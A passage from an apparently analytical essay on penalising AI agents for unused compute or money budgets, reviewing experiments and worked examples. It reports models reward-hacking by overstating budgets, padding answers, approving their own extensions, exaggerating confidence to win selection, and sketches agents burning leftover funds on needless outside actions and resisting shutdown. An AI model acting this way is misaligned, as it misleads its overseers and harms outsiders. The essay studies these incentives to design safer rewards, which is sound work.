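| Correctness only | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
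| Correctness and band | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| Correctness and budget penalty | 84.3%, 1,263 | 76.7%, 2,983 | 21.1%, 7,263 |
| All parts (SelfBudgeter) | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |
| L1-Max, maximum 3,600 | 79.6%, 572 | 76.7%, 1,753 | 17.9%, 5,214 |

On the easy problems, adding the band made answers 71% longer and slightly less accurate. Adding the budget penalty as well brought the length back down. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an idle penalty on budgets that a model sets for itself. A model that has to match its stated budget can lower the budget or lengthen the answer, and without the budget penalty this model seems to have lengthened its answers somewhat.

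The evidence is limited, however. The band didn't lengthen answers on MATH-500, and on AIME it made them much shorter. The table gives the lengths of the answers but not the budgets the model stated. The drop in AIME accuracy from 20.0% to 15.6% is about four answers out of 90, which could easily be chance.

Most of SelfBudgeter's reduction in answer length on easy problems also came without either part. The version trained only for format and correctness cut its average GSM8K answer from 2,865 tokens to 1,258. The budget terms made a bigger difference on harder problems.

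### Asking for more than it uses

A wide band causes a different problem. When Li and colleagues kept α fixed at 0.5, the model at first learned to match its budget to its answers, but later began to state larger budgets while keeping its answers near the bottom of the band. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers didn't intend.

The formula explains why this works. Suppose the model needs 500 tokens. It scores 0.75 if it honestly states 500, but 1 if it states 1,000 and uses 500. The budget penalty doesn't prevent this if the original model, which tended to ramble, had used at least 1,000 tokens on the problem.

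Here the model asks for more tokens than it needs but doesn't use up the extra, because the band allows a large leftover and even rewards it. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually narrowing the band during training until α was 0.1. At that width, a model that needs 500 tokens scores highest by stating about 556, a much smaller exaggeration.

Their best version for matching the stated budget did so 97.7% of the time on GSM8K and 95.8% on a larger set of mathematics problems. But an answer counted as a match if its length was within 50% of the budget, so an agent that asked for 100 GPU-hours and used 60 would have passed. In a smaller analysis, 65% of answers came within 20% of the budget. Versions first trained on longer worked examples matched only 71% to 80% of the time, even by the 50% standard.

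### What the extra tokens contain

A model that fills its budget isn't burning it if the extra tokens are useful. Aggarwal and Welleck counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning in L1's answers. Relative to length, words for checking and correcting were about twice as common in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token answers, and words for drawing conclusions were two to ten times as common. Most words for exploring new ideas were less common in the longer answers.

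In one of the paper's examples, the model has to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens, it gets 391,600 and gives a wrong final answer. With a target of 3,600, it gets the correct sum, 291,600, and solves the problem. But this is a single chosen example, and counting words doesn't show whether a check might find an error or only adds length.

Training a model to write less provides another clue, since the tokens it drops were probably the least useful. Li and colleagues examined 381 easy problems that both the original model and SelfBudgeter solved, and on which SelfBudgeter's answer was at least 30% shorter. In 96% of these cases, the answer was shorter because SelfBudgeter dropped conversational filler such as "Hmm, okay." On other problems in the same test, only the shorter answer was right 173 times, and only the longer one was right 20 times.

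Training for shorter reasoning reduced backtracking as well as filler. Liu and colleagues used another AI model to classify reasoning steps on AIME 2024 and found that backtracking fell from over 30% of labelled steps to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the original model's backtracking was unnecessary, though some backtracking does correct mistakes.

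Experiments that rewarded models for writing more provide more direct evidence of padding. Such rewards are close to idle penalties, because penalising the unused part of a fixed budget amounts to rewarding use.

In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a study of models that explain charts, a reward for longer reasoning sometimes led models to fill their answers with line breaks or repetition. The researchers responded by giving half the reward at 100 tokens, the rest only above a higher threshold, and none to answers with more than five line breaks in a row. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploit rewards for length, which it calls "length hacking".

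A model may be more likely to pad when it can't solve the problem. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that pushed the model hardest to write more when its training accuracy was low. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. A penalty for repeated phrases made the answers shorter and better, so at least in this case, the model didn't simply replace the repetition with other padding.

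Rewarding length doesn't always lead to repetition, the crudest kind of padding. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding only the format and length of its answers. Repetition was high at first, mainly because of formatting errors, but it fell after about 15 training steps and stayed low, though this doesn't prove that the remaining text was useful.

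### From mathematics problems to agents

Agents can learn to respect a budget without a penalty for unused resources. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* trained agents that complete everyday digital tasks by writing code. Some of its rewards penalise resource use from the first action, and others penalise only going over budget. The agents learned to respect their budgets and to adjust their resource use to the difficulty of the task.

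Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *One Policy, Any Budget*. They trained agents to answer questions with a limited number of searches, and gave a larger reward for a correct answer if the agent had left more of its search budget unused. In a test with one small model, this reward raised accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5%. The reported efficiency figures imply that searches also fell from about 1.5 to 1.1 per question.

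The reward for saving carried less weight when few of the agent's attempts at a question were correct, so the agent had less reason to economise on hard questions. When Sun and colleagues kept this weight at its maximum, accuracy was only 35.4%. This is some reason to think the early stopping in the L1-Max experiments comes partly from rewarding savings equally on easy and hard problems.

Neither study tested an idle penalty, and the experiments that did used small models on mathematics problems. Those experiments are good evidence that a training penalty for unused tokens can teach a model to habitually use them, and weaker evidence that the habit carries over to tasks where using more tokens helps little. They support the concern about putting an idle penalty in the training reward. They are weaker evidence about an agent that is only told in its instructions that unused hours will count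 against it, because that agent has had no chance to learn from the penalty.

On mathematics problems, a model can also waste its budget only by writing more text, which usually harms nobody and may improve the answer. An agent with 40 spare GPU-hours could run a useful check, repeat an old calculation or start something nobody asked for, and L1 and BudgetThinker don't show which it would do. They also don't show whether it would hide the waste from a monitor, because their models faced no penalty for padding and had no monitor.

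There is even less evidence about requests. SelfBudgeter's model asked for tokens in a single line of text, and nobody could refuse or reduce the request. A better experiment would train two copies of the same agent, one with an idle penalty and one without, let both request GPU-hours before each task, and compare their requests with what the tasks needed.

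## Do current AI agents respond to budgets and request channels?

Most agents in use today have probably never trained under an idle penalty. They might still hoard resources, burn what they have left, or misstate what they need. So far they show little sign of hoarding or burning, mainly because they take so little notice of their budgets. But they forecast their needs badly, and some exaggerate those needs when their answer decides whether they get a resource.

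### A budget counter that changed nothing

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes 2026 experiments on a coding agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent fixed bugs in real software, taken from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Its prompt showed how many tokens it had used and how many remained, and warned that going over the budget would stop the run and fail the task.

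Agents from several model families never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. The counter also made no meaningful difference to how many tasks they solved, how many tokens they spent or how many turns they took.

Ramp then told the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens, and again saw no change. This is roughly an idle penalty in reverse, since it penalizes use instead of leftovers. An agent that ignores this rule in its prompt may well ignore an idle penalty too, in which case the penalty would neither restrain its requests nor make it burn leftover budget.

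The agent also had a tool for requesting more budget, but it never used it in over 5,000 turns. An agent that hoarded resources would surely have tried it. The agent wasn't being thrifty either, because some tasks of this kind needed more tokens. For a later experiment, Ramp collected 50 runs that had reached the limit and would have succeeded with a larger budget.

### Approving its own extension

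Since the agent wouldn't ask for more budget, Ramp stopped it at the limit and made it choose between an extension and ending the work. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when the prompt made approval the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. The reasons it gave followed the prompt more closely than the state of its code.

These high rates don't show that the agent was greedy, because it was told to finish the task, would fail if it stopped, and faced no penalty for using more tokens. Such an agent should carry on if it has any chance of success, much as the agent in the earlier model requests the full 100 hours when there is no penalty.

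### A separate approver

Ramp next gave the decision to a second model, which had no part in the coding. When the agent reached its limit, the second model received the task, the number of tokens used, and a record of the files changed, tests run and commands executed, but not the agent's own view of its progress.

The approver scored 1 point if it approved and the agent went on to succeed, and 0 if it approved and the agent failed. If it refused, it scored half a point either way. When the agent's chance of success is *p*, the average scores are

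$$\mathbb{E}[\text{approve}]=p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{refuse}]=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the approver should approve only if *p* is above one half. In effect, the rule prices an extension at half the value of a finished task.

Ramp tested six models on 100 stopped runs. Half of the runs would have succeeded with more budget, so an approver that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time. In some trials, the prompt included a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was either always right or always wrong.

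| Approver | Correct with no advice | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. Ramp attributes the weak results to optimism and says that four of the six models approved in almost every case. But its own accuracy figures imply that each model approved between 53% and 59% of the runs, so the models' main problem was that they couldn't tell promising runs from hopeless ones.

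All six models made the right decision every time when the prompt gave the probability of success for the particular task, so the arithmetic wasn't the difficulty. Telling them only that about half of such runs succeed barely helped, as expected, because the two choices are equally good at that rate.

Most of the approvers followed the colleague's advice even when it was wrong, and a warning that the advice might be mistaken helped only slightly. This matters for request channels because the advice is most likely to come from the agent that wants the extension. Ramp kept the agent's opinion out of the approver's prompt. An operator who lets agents argue for their own requests could lose much of the benefit of a separate approver.

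Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that a separate system should make spending decisions. The experiments do support taking those decisions away from the agent, which approved nearly everything, but they give much weaker support for handing them to another language model, unless that model has a good forecast.

### Do agents use whatever they get?

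*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used its search budget on difficult questions that required searching the web. The agent averaged 13.77 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, so it left about 86 of the 100 unused.

The small increase probably came from the 9% of questions on which the agent had reached the lower limit. On the rest, it stopped when it settled on an answer or gave up, so the larger budget made little difference. This version of the agent had no display of its remaining budget, so the result doesn't show whether it would ignore a leftover it could see.

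An experiment with simulated customer-service tasks comes closer to testing that. The agent, which ran on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw its balance after each step, along with an instruction to make the best use of its resources. When researchers raised its limit from 10 tool calls to 50, its average use rose only from 5.4 calls to 6.8, leaving more than 40 unused.

The researchers also pushed the web-search agent to use more of its budget. Whenever it proposed an answer, they added a message saying that it still had budget and should look at other sources. They stopped once the agent had declined to use any tool five times in a row. The extra searching improved accuracy up to a point, so at least some of it was useful. But the agent eventually stopped searching despite the reminders, which an agent trying to use up its budget would not do.

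Budget displays can nevertheless affect behaviour. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 36.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a budget display and 55.4% with one. It made about 46 calls in both cases. Ramp used the same benchmark and the same simple software for running the agent, but its counter had no effect.

The two studies used different models and different kinds of budget, and an agent can count tool calls more easily than tokens. Another likely reason for the difference in results is that the budget display in *Budget-Aware Tool Use* came with advice on what to do at each budget level. For web search, for example, the advice was to try several varied searches while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused search when less than 30% remained. Ramp gave its agent a number and a warning, but no such advice.

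### One budget for several problems

An agent has more reason to watch its budget when it can use what it saves on something else. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems with one shared budget, which resembles letting unused budget roll over from one problem to the next.

Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. In the version with tools, the agent could see how many actions it had used and how many remained. Wang and colleagues compared its score with the best it could have achieved by dividing the same budget differently, which they estimated from its results when it worked on each problem alone.

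With the tighter budget, the most common mistake for four of the six main models was using too much of it on other problems. With the looser budget, the most common mistake for four of the six was giving up on a problem after partial progress, although they had solved the same problem when it was the only one. These models failed to use the budget where it would help, which is the opposite of burning it.

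The models differed widely. With tools and the looser budget, Claude Opus 4.8 fell only 3% to 11% short of the ideal score, depending on the subject, while Tencent's Hy-3 fell 61% to 81% short. The ideal is a somewhat unfair standard because it uses hindsight about which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each would use. Still, most of these agents did not reliably weigh one use of their budget against another, so rollover may guide their spending less well than it guided the US Justice Department's.

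### How badly do agents forecast what they still need?

An agent's request for more budget can only be as good as its forecast of what it will need. *BAGEN* tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs, and managing a warehouse for a simulated business. Each model saw replays of its own runs, which had no budget limit. At every turn, it either gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible.

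In runs that succeeded, the predicted range contained the true amount 0% to about 50% of the time, depending on the model and the task. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant did best with 44%, and Qwen3 235B did worst with 6.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most repairs but got the range right only 30% of the time, so being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at predicting how much the task will use.

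The models' ranges may have been too narrow partly because the question asked for ranges as tight as possible and didn't specify how often they should contain the correct value. But that can't explain why the models guessed too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task.

An idle penalty would apply to only one of these errors. It would penalize an honest agent that guesses too high, but an agent that guesses too low runs out and has no unused budget to penalize. *BAGEN* found that agents guess too low more often, so the penalty would miss the more common error.

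Clock time would be different because models tend to overestimate it, as two of the studies described earlier found, so a penalty for unused minutes would fall on honest agents on most tasks. In both cases, a leftover from a current agent would more often result from a poor forecast, or from a generous budget that someone else had set, than from padding. The operator might still mistake it for padding.

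Penalizing agents for their errors would help only if they could learn from the penalty. *BAGEN* suggests that training can help somewhat. Training a small model on the puzzles raised the share of its ranges that contained the true amount from 10.5% to 47%. In separate training runs, the same model reached 57% on search questions and 79% on the warehouse's costs, but it gave no usable ranges on software repairs. The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained on one kind of task keeping only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another.

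When the researchers skipped the worked examples and trained the small model only on a reward for its forecasts, it learned to call every task impossible or to give answers in an invalid format.

Even poor forecasts have some use, though. Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator can recover unused budget this way without penalising anyone for requesting it.

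### When the answer decides who is chosen

The agents described so far were inattentive or mistaken, but not strategic. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that models will also exaggerate when they benefit from it. The study used groups of six agents that each gathered documents to help answer a question. Each agent stated its confidence, from 0 to 1, that its material was relevant, and a coordinator selected the two most confident agents. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the other four on two small Qwen models.

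Zhou and colleagues first recorded each agent's confidence when nothing depended on it. They then asked again, with the same documents, and told the agent that it would benefit from being selected. Average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a control in which they only repeated the question. Without any training to do so, 95.8% of the agents whose original confidence was too low for selection now reported enough confidence to be selected.

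A scoring rule reduced the exaggeration but didn't end it. The rule gives an agent

$$1-(r-y)^2$$

points, where *r* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 if its material proves relevant and 0 if not. On its own, this rewards honesty, because an agent that exaggerates by an amount *d* loses *d*² points on average. With the rule in place, confidence rose by only 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that should have missed selection still claimed enough to get in.

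This is because an agent gets the whole benefit of selection as soon as it crosses the threshold, but loses very little from a small exaggeration. If selection is worth 0.04 points, any exaggeration of less than 0.2 that gets the agent selected is worthwhile. A stricter rule shrinks this margin but never removes it, since some agents will always be just below the threshold.

An agent that wants more budget can be in the same position. Ramp's approver was supposed to grant an extension if the chance of success was above 50%. If the approver had relied on the agent's own estimate, an agent that believed its chance was 45% would have had an incentive to claim 55%.

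Zhou and colleagues designed an audited mechanism to remove the incentive. It deducts from a selected agent's score whatever the agent gains by being selected, plus any loss its selection causes the other agents. The coordinator then checks a random sample of the agents' material, 30% by default. It scores the sampled agents on their stated confidence and gives them credit if they were selected and their material was relevant. It gives these points extra weight to make up for the agents it didn't check. If the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent, an agent that maximises its average score does best by being honest.

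In tests of this mechanism on real models, the agent had a tool that listed the average payoff of each answer it could give, without marking the best one. The table compares the results with those of the scoring rule alone and those of a simpler mechanism that applies the scoring rule and cancels the benefit of selection but omits the charge for harm to others.

| With the payoff tool | Average distance from original confidence | Unqualified agents that claimed enough for selection | Same selection as with honest answers |
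|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Simpler mechanism | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both corrections worked well, and the simpler one reproduced the honest selection more often. But it isn't clear how well models would do without the tool, since an agent has no reason to stop exaggerating until it understands that exaggeration no longer helps it.

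With the scoring rule alone, the tool seems to have increased exaggeration. When agents could see the payoffs, 75.3% exaggerated enough to pass the threshold, compared with 51.6% when they couldn't. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that a flawed rule can look safer than it is when the agents facing it are poor at working out which choice has the highest payoff.

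The corrections also depend on knowing what selection is worth. In simulations where agents always chose the answer with the best payoff, a 5% error in that value cut the share of honest selections to 46.5% for the audited mechanism and to about 15% for the simpler one. An operator who grants GPU-hours would have the same problem, because the value of an extra hour to the agent is usually hard to observe.

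### Is the worry about burning premature?

Ramp's results suggest that burning is probably not yet a problem with today's agents when the penalty appears only in the prompt. An agent that never mentions its budget is unlikely to run chips for nothing just to avoid having hours left over.

An agent that doesn't notice the penalty won't burn its spare hours, but it won't trim its request either, so its lack of response is no argument for the penalty. The penalty can help only once agents respond to it, and they can then respond by burning spare hours instead of requesting fewer.

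Agents' indifference to budgets also seems to depend on how the budget comes up. Ramp's agent ignored a counter in the background of a coding task, but when it had to make a decision, a change of wording altered what it chose. The agents studied by Zhou and colleagues exaggerated when they were asked for a number and told what it would get them. A request channel that makes every agent name an amount before it starts is more like the Zhou study. Agents ignored an optional request tool, but that is therefore weak evidence of what they would write on a compulsory form.

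Agents can also use up a budget when their instructions call for it. When asked to work for a full period, GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model Ramp tested, sometimes slept until the time was up. It can evidently track a budget and use all of it.

Training could stop agents from ignoring budgets. Ramp suggests that agents ignore budgets now because nothing in their training rewards frugality. The small models in L1 and SelfBudgeter were trained on rewards tied to a budget, and they learned to fill their targets or to overstate what they needed. Developers have a commercial reason to train agents to respond to budgets, because Ramp's customers have increased their spending on tokens thirteenfold since January 2025.

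An agent can learn to track its budget without learning to burn it. If its reward rises when it saves tokens, it has an incentive to leave them unused. Burning becomes likely when the agent tracks its budget and also loses reward for what is left. An idle penalty in the training reward would create both conditions, because the agent would learn to track its budget to avoid losing reward.

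## When does burning a budget do more than waste it?

Burning a granted budget does more than waste it when the agent spends it on actions that affect people or systems outside its own workspace. A pointless calculation wastes money and electricity, but an agent that can send messages or buy services can also burn its budget in ways that take up strangers' time or leave others with something to clean up.

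### Forty dollars in two workspaces

Suppose an agent asks for 100 dollars to find a supplier of laboratory glassware and finishes the job after spending 60. With an idle penalty of one point per dollar, the agent would lose 40 points by returning the other 40 dollars.

In the first workspace, the agent can read saved copies of the suppliers' catalogues but can't connect to anything else. The only thing it can buy is more of its own tokens, so it uses up the money by writing filler that nobody will read. The only harm is the operator's loss of 40 dollars.

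In the second workspace, the agent also has an email account, a payment card, a cloud account and permission to start sub-agents that work on parts of its task, so it can spend the same 40 dollars in other ways.

| What the agent does | What happens outside | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs paid searches of a company database | Colleagues may find their shared quota used up | No, but the harm is small |
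| Asks more suppliers for quotes | Their staff prepare offers for an order that will never come | No |
| Puts a comparison website online | The site keeps running, perhaps with security holes | Mostly, once someone notices |
| Starts ten sub-agents to check the result | Each can do any of the above | It depends on what they did |

The bill is 40 dollars in both workspaces, so the operator can't tell from the spending alone whether anyone else was affected. Sub-agents make this harder, because if the agent divides its whole budget among them at 4 dollars each, it has nothing left over, but each sub-agent may then face its own idle penalty.

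### Which way of burning would the agent choose?

An agent that responds to its score will burn its budget in the way that has the lowest burn cost for it. Harm to others affects this choice only if it also raises that burn cost, for instance because a supplier complains. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier paper by Amodei and others on the general problem that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage.

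In an invented example, an agent loses 40 points if it returns the 40 dollars and 2 points if it burns them on filler. If it burns them on needless quote requests, it loses 4 points, because the requests take slightly more work, and does 30 points of harm to the suppliers. The agent chooses filler. The operator then installs a monitor that catches filler, which raises the penalty for that option to 20 points, so the agent switches to quote requests. The filler disappears from the logs, but the suppliers are now 30 points worse off.

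An idle penalty of 0.05 points per dollar would have avoided this, because the agent would then have lost only 2 points by returning the money.

This argument is an inference, because none of the experiments described so far gave an agent both an idle penalty and a choice between harmless and harmful ways of burning its budget. There is also good reason to doubt it, because the easiest way to burn a budget is often harmless. When GPT-6 Astra had to fill a set period, it slept or re-checked its work. If filler were no longer accepted, an agent might well re-check its work before it resorted to writing to strangers. Its training may also have made it reluctant to bother people.

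The doubt is weaker when the agent can use its grant only by acting on the world. An agent can burn an advertising budget only by buying advertisements, not by thinking for longer. An idle penalty then directly rewards needless outside action, whether or not anyone checks for filler.

A good test would be a simulated office where an agent finishes its task with money left over and can write filler, re-check its work, search a paid database or email simulated suppliers. Researchers would run the test with and without an idle penalty, and with and without a monitor for filler. If the argument is right, needless emails should be most common when the penalty and the monitor are both present. If the agent re-checked its work or returned the money instead, there would be much less to worry about.

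### Did airlines fly planes to keep their slots?

A rule against leaving airport slots unused may have harmed outsiders. A slot is the right to take off or land at a busy airport at a set time. *‘Ghost flights’* (Soone, 2022) describes the normal European Union rule, under which an airline that uses at least 80% of its slots over a season can keep them for the same season the next year. Otherwise, the under-used slots go into a pool for other airlines.

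This is a clawback with a threshold, so a few extra flights can save a whole series of slots. The 2021–22 winter season lasted 21 weeks, so an airline with one slot every Monday would have had to use 17 of its 21 slots under the normal rule. If it had enough passengers for only nine flights, it could have saved the series by flying eight more. The airline would have paid for the fuel and crew, but other people would have borne most of the harm from the emissions.

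The EU suspended the rule in March 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air travel, partly to prevent such flights. It brought the rule back a year later with a threshold of 50%. The European Commission's *Aviation* (2021) kept that threshold for the winter of 2021–22, which would reduce our airline's extra flights from eight to two. The rule also didn't apply on routes where government restrictions severely impeded travel. But airlines could no longer hand back up to half of their slots before the season began and keep their rights to them, as they could in the summer of 2021, because the Commission had no power to extend that option.

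In December 2021, Lufthansa head Carsten Spohr told a German newspaper that the group would cancel 33,000 flights, around 10% of its winter schedule, according to FlightGlobal. He would have cancelled more, but said Lufthansa had to operate "18,000 extra, unnecessary flights, just to secure our takeoff and landing rights" (DW, *Lufthansa cuts winter flights over low demand*). If 33,000 flights were 10% of the schedule, 18,000 were between 5% and 6%.

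The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Euronews (2022) quoted Spohr as saying "empty, unnecessary flights". In *EU bureaucracy*, two members of the European Parliament, Vilimsky and Mayer (2022), then asked the Commission about 18,000 "empty flights" and 3,000 flights "without passengers" at Brussels Airlines, which Lufthansa owns. But Spohr also said that the airline was running 60% as many flights as in 2019, with roughly half as many passengers. The average flight therefore carried about five-sixths as many people as before the pandemic, though the 18,000 may have been much emptier than average.

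The Commission rejected the complaint. An official quoted in RTÉ's *No evidence of "ghost flights"* said the Commission had no evidence of empty flights from any airline, including Lufthansa. European air traffic that winter was at 73–78% of its 2019 level, well above the 50% threshold. A spokesman called flying a route "a commercial decision by the airline company and not a result of EU rules" (Johnson, in *EU claims its rules do not compel airlines to make ‘ghost’ flights*).

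Lufthansa replied that the exception for restricted routes was slow and bureaucratic, and needed approval at both airports. Hetzner (2022), in *Airlines square off with the EU and one another over ‘ghost flight’*, adds that many of Lufthansa's short flights bring passengers to a hub for long-distance ones. Cancelling the short flights would have disrupted onward journeys, so some of the 18,000 flights may have been useful even with few people on board.

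The traffic figures are inconclusive because the threshold applied to each series of slots, so an airline could be above 50% overall and below it on Monday mornings. The parties also had their own interests. Lufthansa wanted looser rules, Ryanair wanted slots that its rivals might lose, and airports earn money from flights. None of their statements identifies the 18,000 flights or gives the number of passengers on each.

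Part of the dispute is over what counts as a ghost flight. ACI EUROPE's *EU rules on airport slot thresholds offer protection for airlines* (2022), a statement by the airports' trade body, defines one as a flight that carries no passengers and was never offered for sale. A flight with three paying passengers doesn't qualify, but it still counts as burning if the airline would have cancelled it without the rule. Spohr said the rule caused unnecessary flights in this sense, and he could be right even if the Commission was also right that there was no evidence of empty ones.

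British figures don't settle the question either. National Geographic cites The Guardian's count, based on government data, of 15,000 ghost flights since March 2020. But the EU suspended the slot rule that month, so the rule can't explain the earliest of these flights. The British government also said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Aviation*, that some nearly empty flights may have carried vital cargo.

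The slots case is therefore weak evidence of how often such rules cause harmful burning. It is better evidence that a relief procedure may not be enough if it is inconvenient to use, since Lufthansa said it sometimes found flying easier than asking for an exemption.

### Stopping early costs reward

Operators often want an agent to finish a limited task and then stop, partly because a stopped agent can do no further harm. Once the task is done, an idle penalty discourages stopping. Suppose finding the glassware supplier is worth 50 points. If the agent stops after spending 60 dollars, it scores only 10, because it loses 40 for the unspent money. If it first burns that money on unmonitored filler, it scores 48. If delivering the result ends the run, the agent also has a reason to withhold the result until the money is gone.

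The penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep others from stopping it. If an operator sees that the job is finished and shuts the agent down, the agent loses 40 points. The operator could waive the penalty for interrupted runs, but then an agent that finished early would benefit from getting itself interrupted. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent should have an incentive to accept shutdown but not to shut itself down. With a clawback and no charge, the leftover creates neither problem, because unspent money doesn't affect the score no matter who ends the run.

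### Would a penalty for side effects help?

A designer could keep the idle penalty and add a second penalty for side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI should maximise

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on *u*, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous task score.

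*R* is measured by comparing the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never was. One version compares millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's own electricity use can't be one of them, because it changes whenever the AI runs. This measure would therefore hardly register filler. It would probably also miss a few dozen needless emails, since it is meant to catch a powerful AI before the AI makes sweeping changes.

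Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at what the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. They compare the current state $s_t$ with $s'_t$, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step:

$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;s)-\mathrm{Reach}(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

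Here $\mathrm{Reach}(x;s)$ is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and the sum covers every possible state. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After its first irreversible action, an agent with leftover budget could therefore do more damage without increasing its penalty. Relative reachability accounts for how much the agent has made unreachable.

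The version that ignores how long it takes to reach a state doesn't penalize reversible actions. An agent could put a test server online and then delete it without a penalty, but it can't undo sending an email. That would steer the agent towards less harmful ways of burning the budget, though the agent would still waste the money.

Turner and colleagues use a set of auxiliary goals, which are objectives other than the task, and penalise any change in how well the agent could achieve them. With μ again as the weight, the penalty for an action *a* in state *s* is

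$$\mu\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i$ is the score that the agent could still achieve on goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore costs zero. The goals needn't describe the harm in question. In experiments on small grids, where the side effects included pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, five randomly generated goals were enough.

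### When one penalty outweighs the other

Suppose our agent has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10, 10 and 20 if it did nothing. Needless quote requests annoy the suppliers, which lowers the first score to 9 and the third to 17. The total change is 4 out of 40, or 0.1, so the agent now loses 4 + 0.1μ points by burning the money this way. Filler changes none of the three scores, and the agent loses 20 points for using it because of the monitor.

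| Weight μ | Cost of quote requests | Cost of filler | Cost of returning the money | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 40 | Quote requests |
| 100 | 14 | 20 | 40 | Quote requests |
| 200 | 24 | 20 | 40 | Filler |
| 400 | 44 | 20 | 40 | Filler |

Above a weight of 160, the agent goes back to filler. The side-effect penalty protects the suppliers as long as it makes the harmful way of burning the budget worse for the agent than the harmless one. It doesn't have to outweigh the idle penalty. If quote requests were the only way to use up the money, the weight would have to exceed 360 before the agent returned it.

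But no weight makes the agent return the money while filler is available, because filler has no measured side effects. Without the idle penalty, returning the money would carry no penalty, and the agent would have no reason to send needless requests even with μ at zero.

High weights also restrict what the agent can do for the task. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and then lowering it gradually. They warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

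A high weight can also interfere with stopping. In the grid experiments, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The formula counted this as a total loss, so reaching a goal worth 1 point earned the agent only 1 − μ points, and agents with a weight above 1 never finished. By the same arithmetic, our agent would leave its 50-point job unfinished at any weight above 50, far below the 160 needed to protect the suppliers. Both penalties would then discourage it from stopping early. A designer can avoid this by treating the end of the run as equivalent to doing nothing.

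But doing nothing isn't always a good standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Many small actions

Side-effect measures may also miss harm caused by many small actions together. Suppose the agent starts 40 sub-agents that each send one email to the same supplier, and the supplier blocks the operator's whole company after 20 emails. Each sub-agent measures its effect by comparing what happens if it sends its email with what happens if it doesn't. The other 39 emails arrive either way, so the supplier blocks the company in both cases, and each sub-agent measures an effect of zero.

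Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch for a particular issue. Indifference wouldn't help here, because each email is also harmless by itself. The operator could instead score the parent agent on the combined effect of its sub-agents. That would detect the block if at least one auxiliary goal depended on dealing with the supplier.

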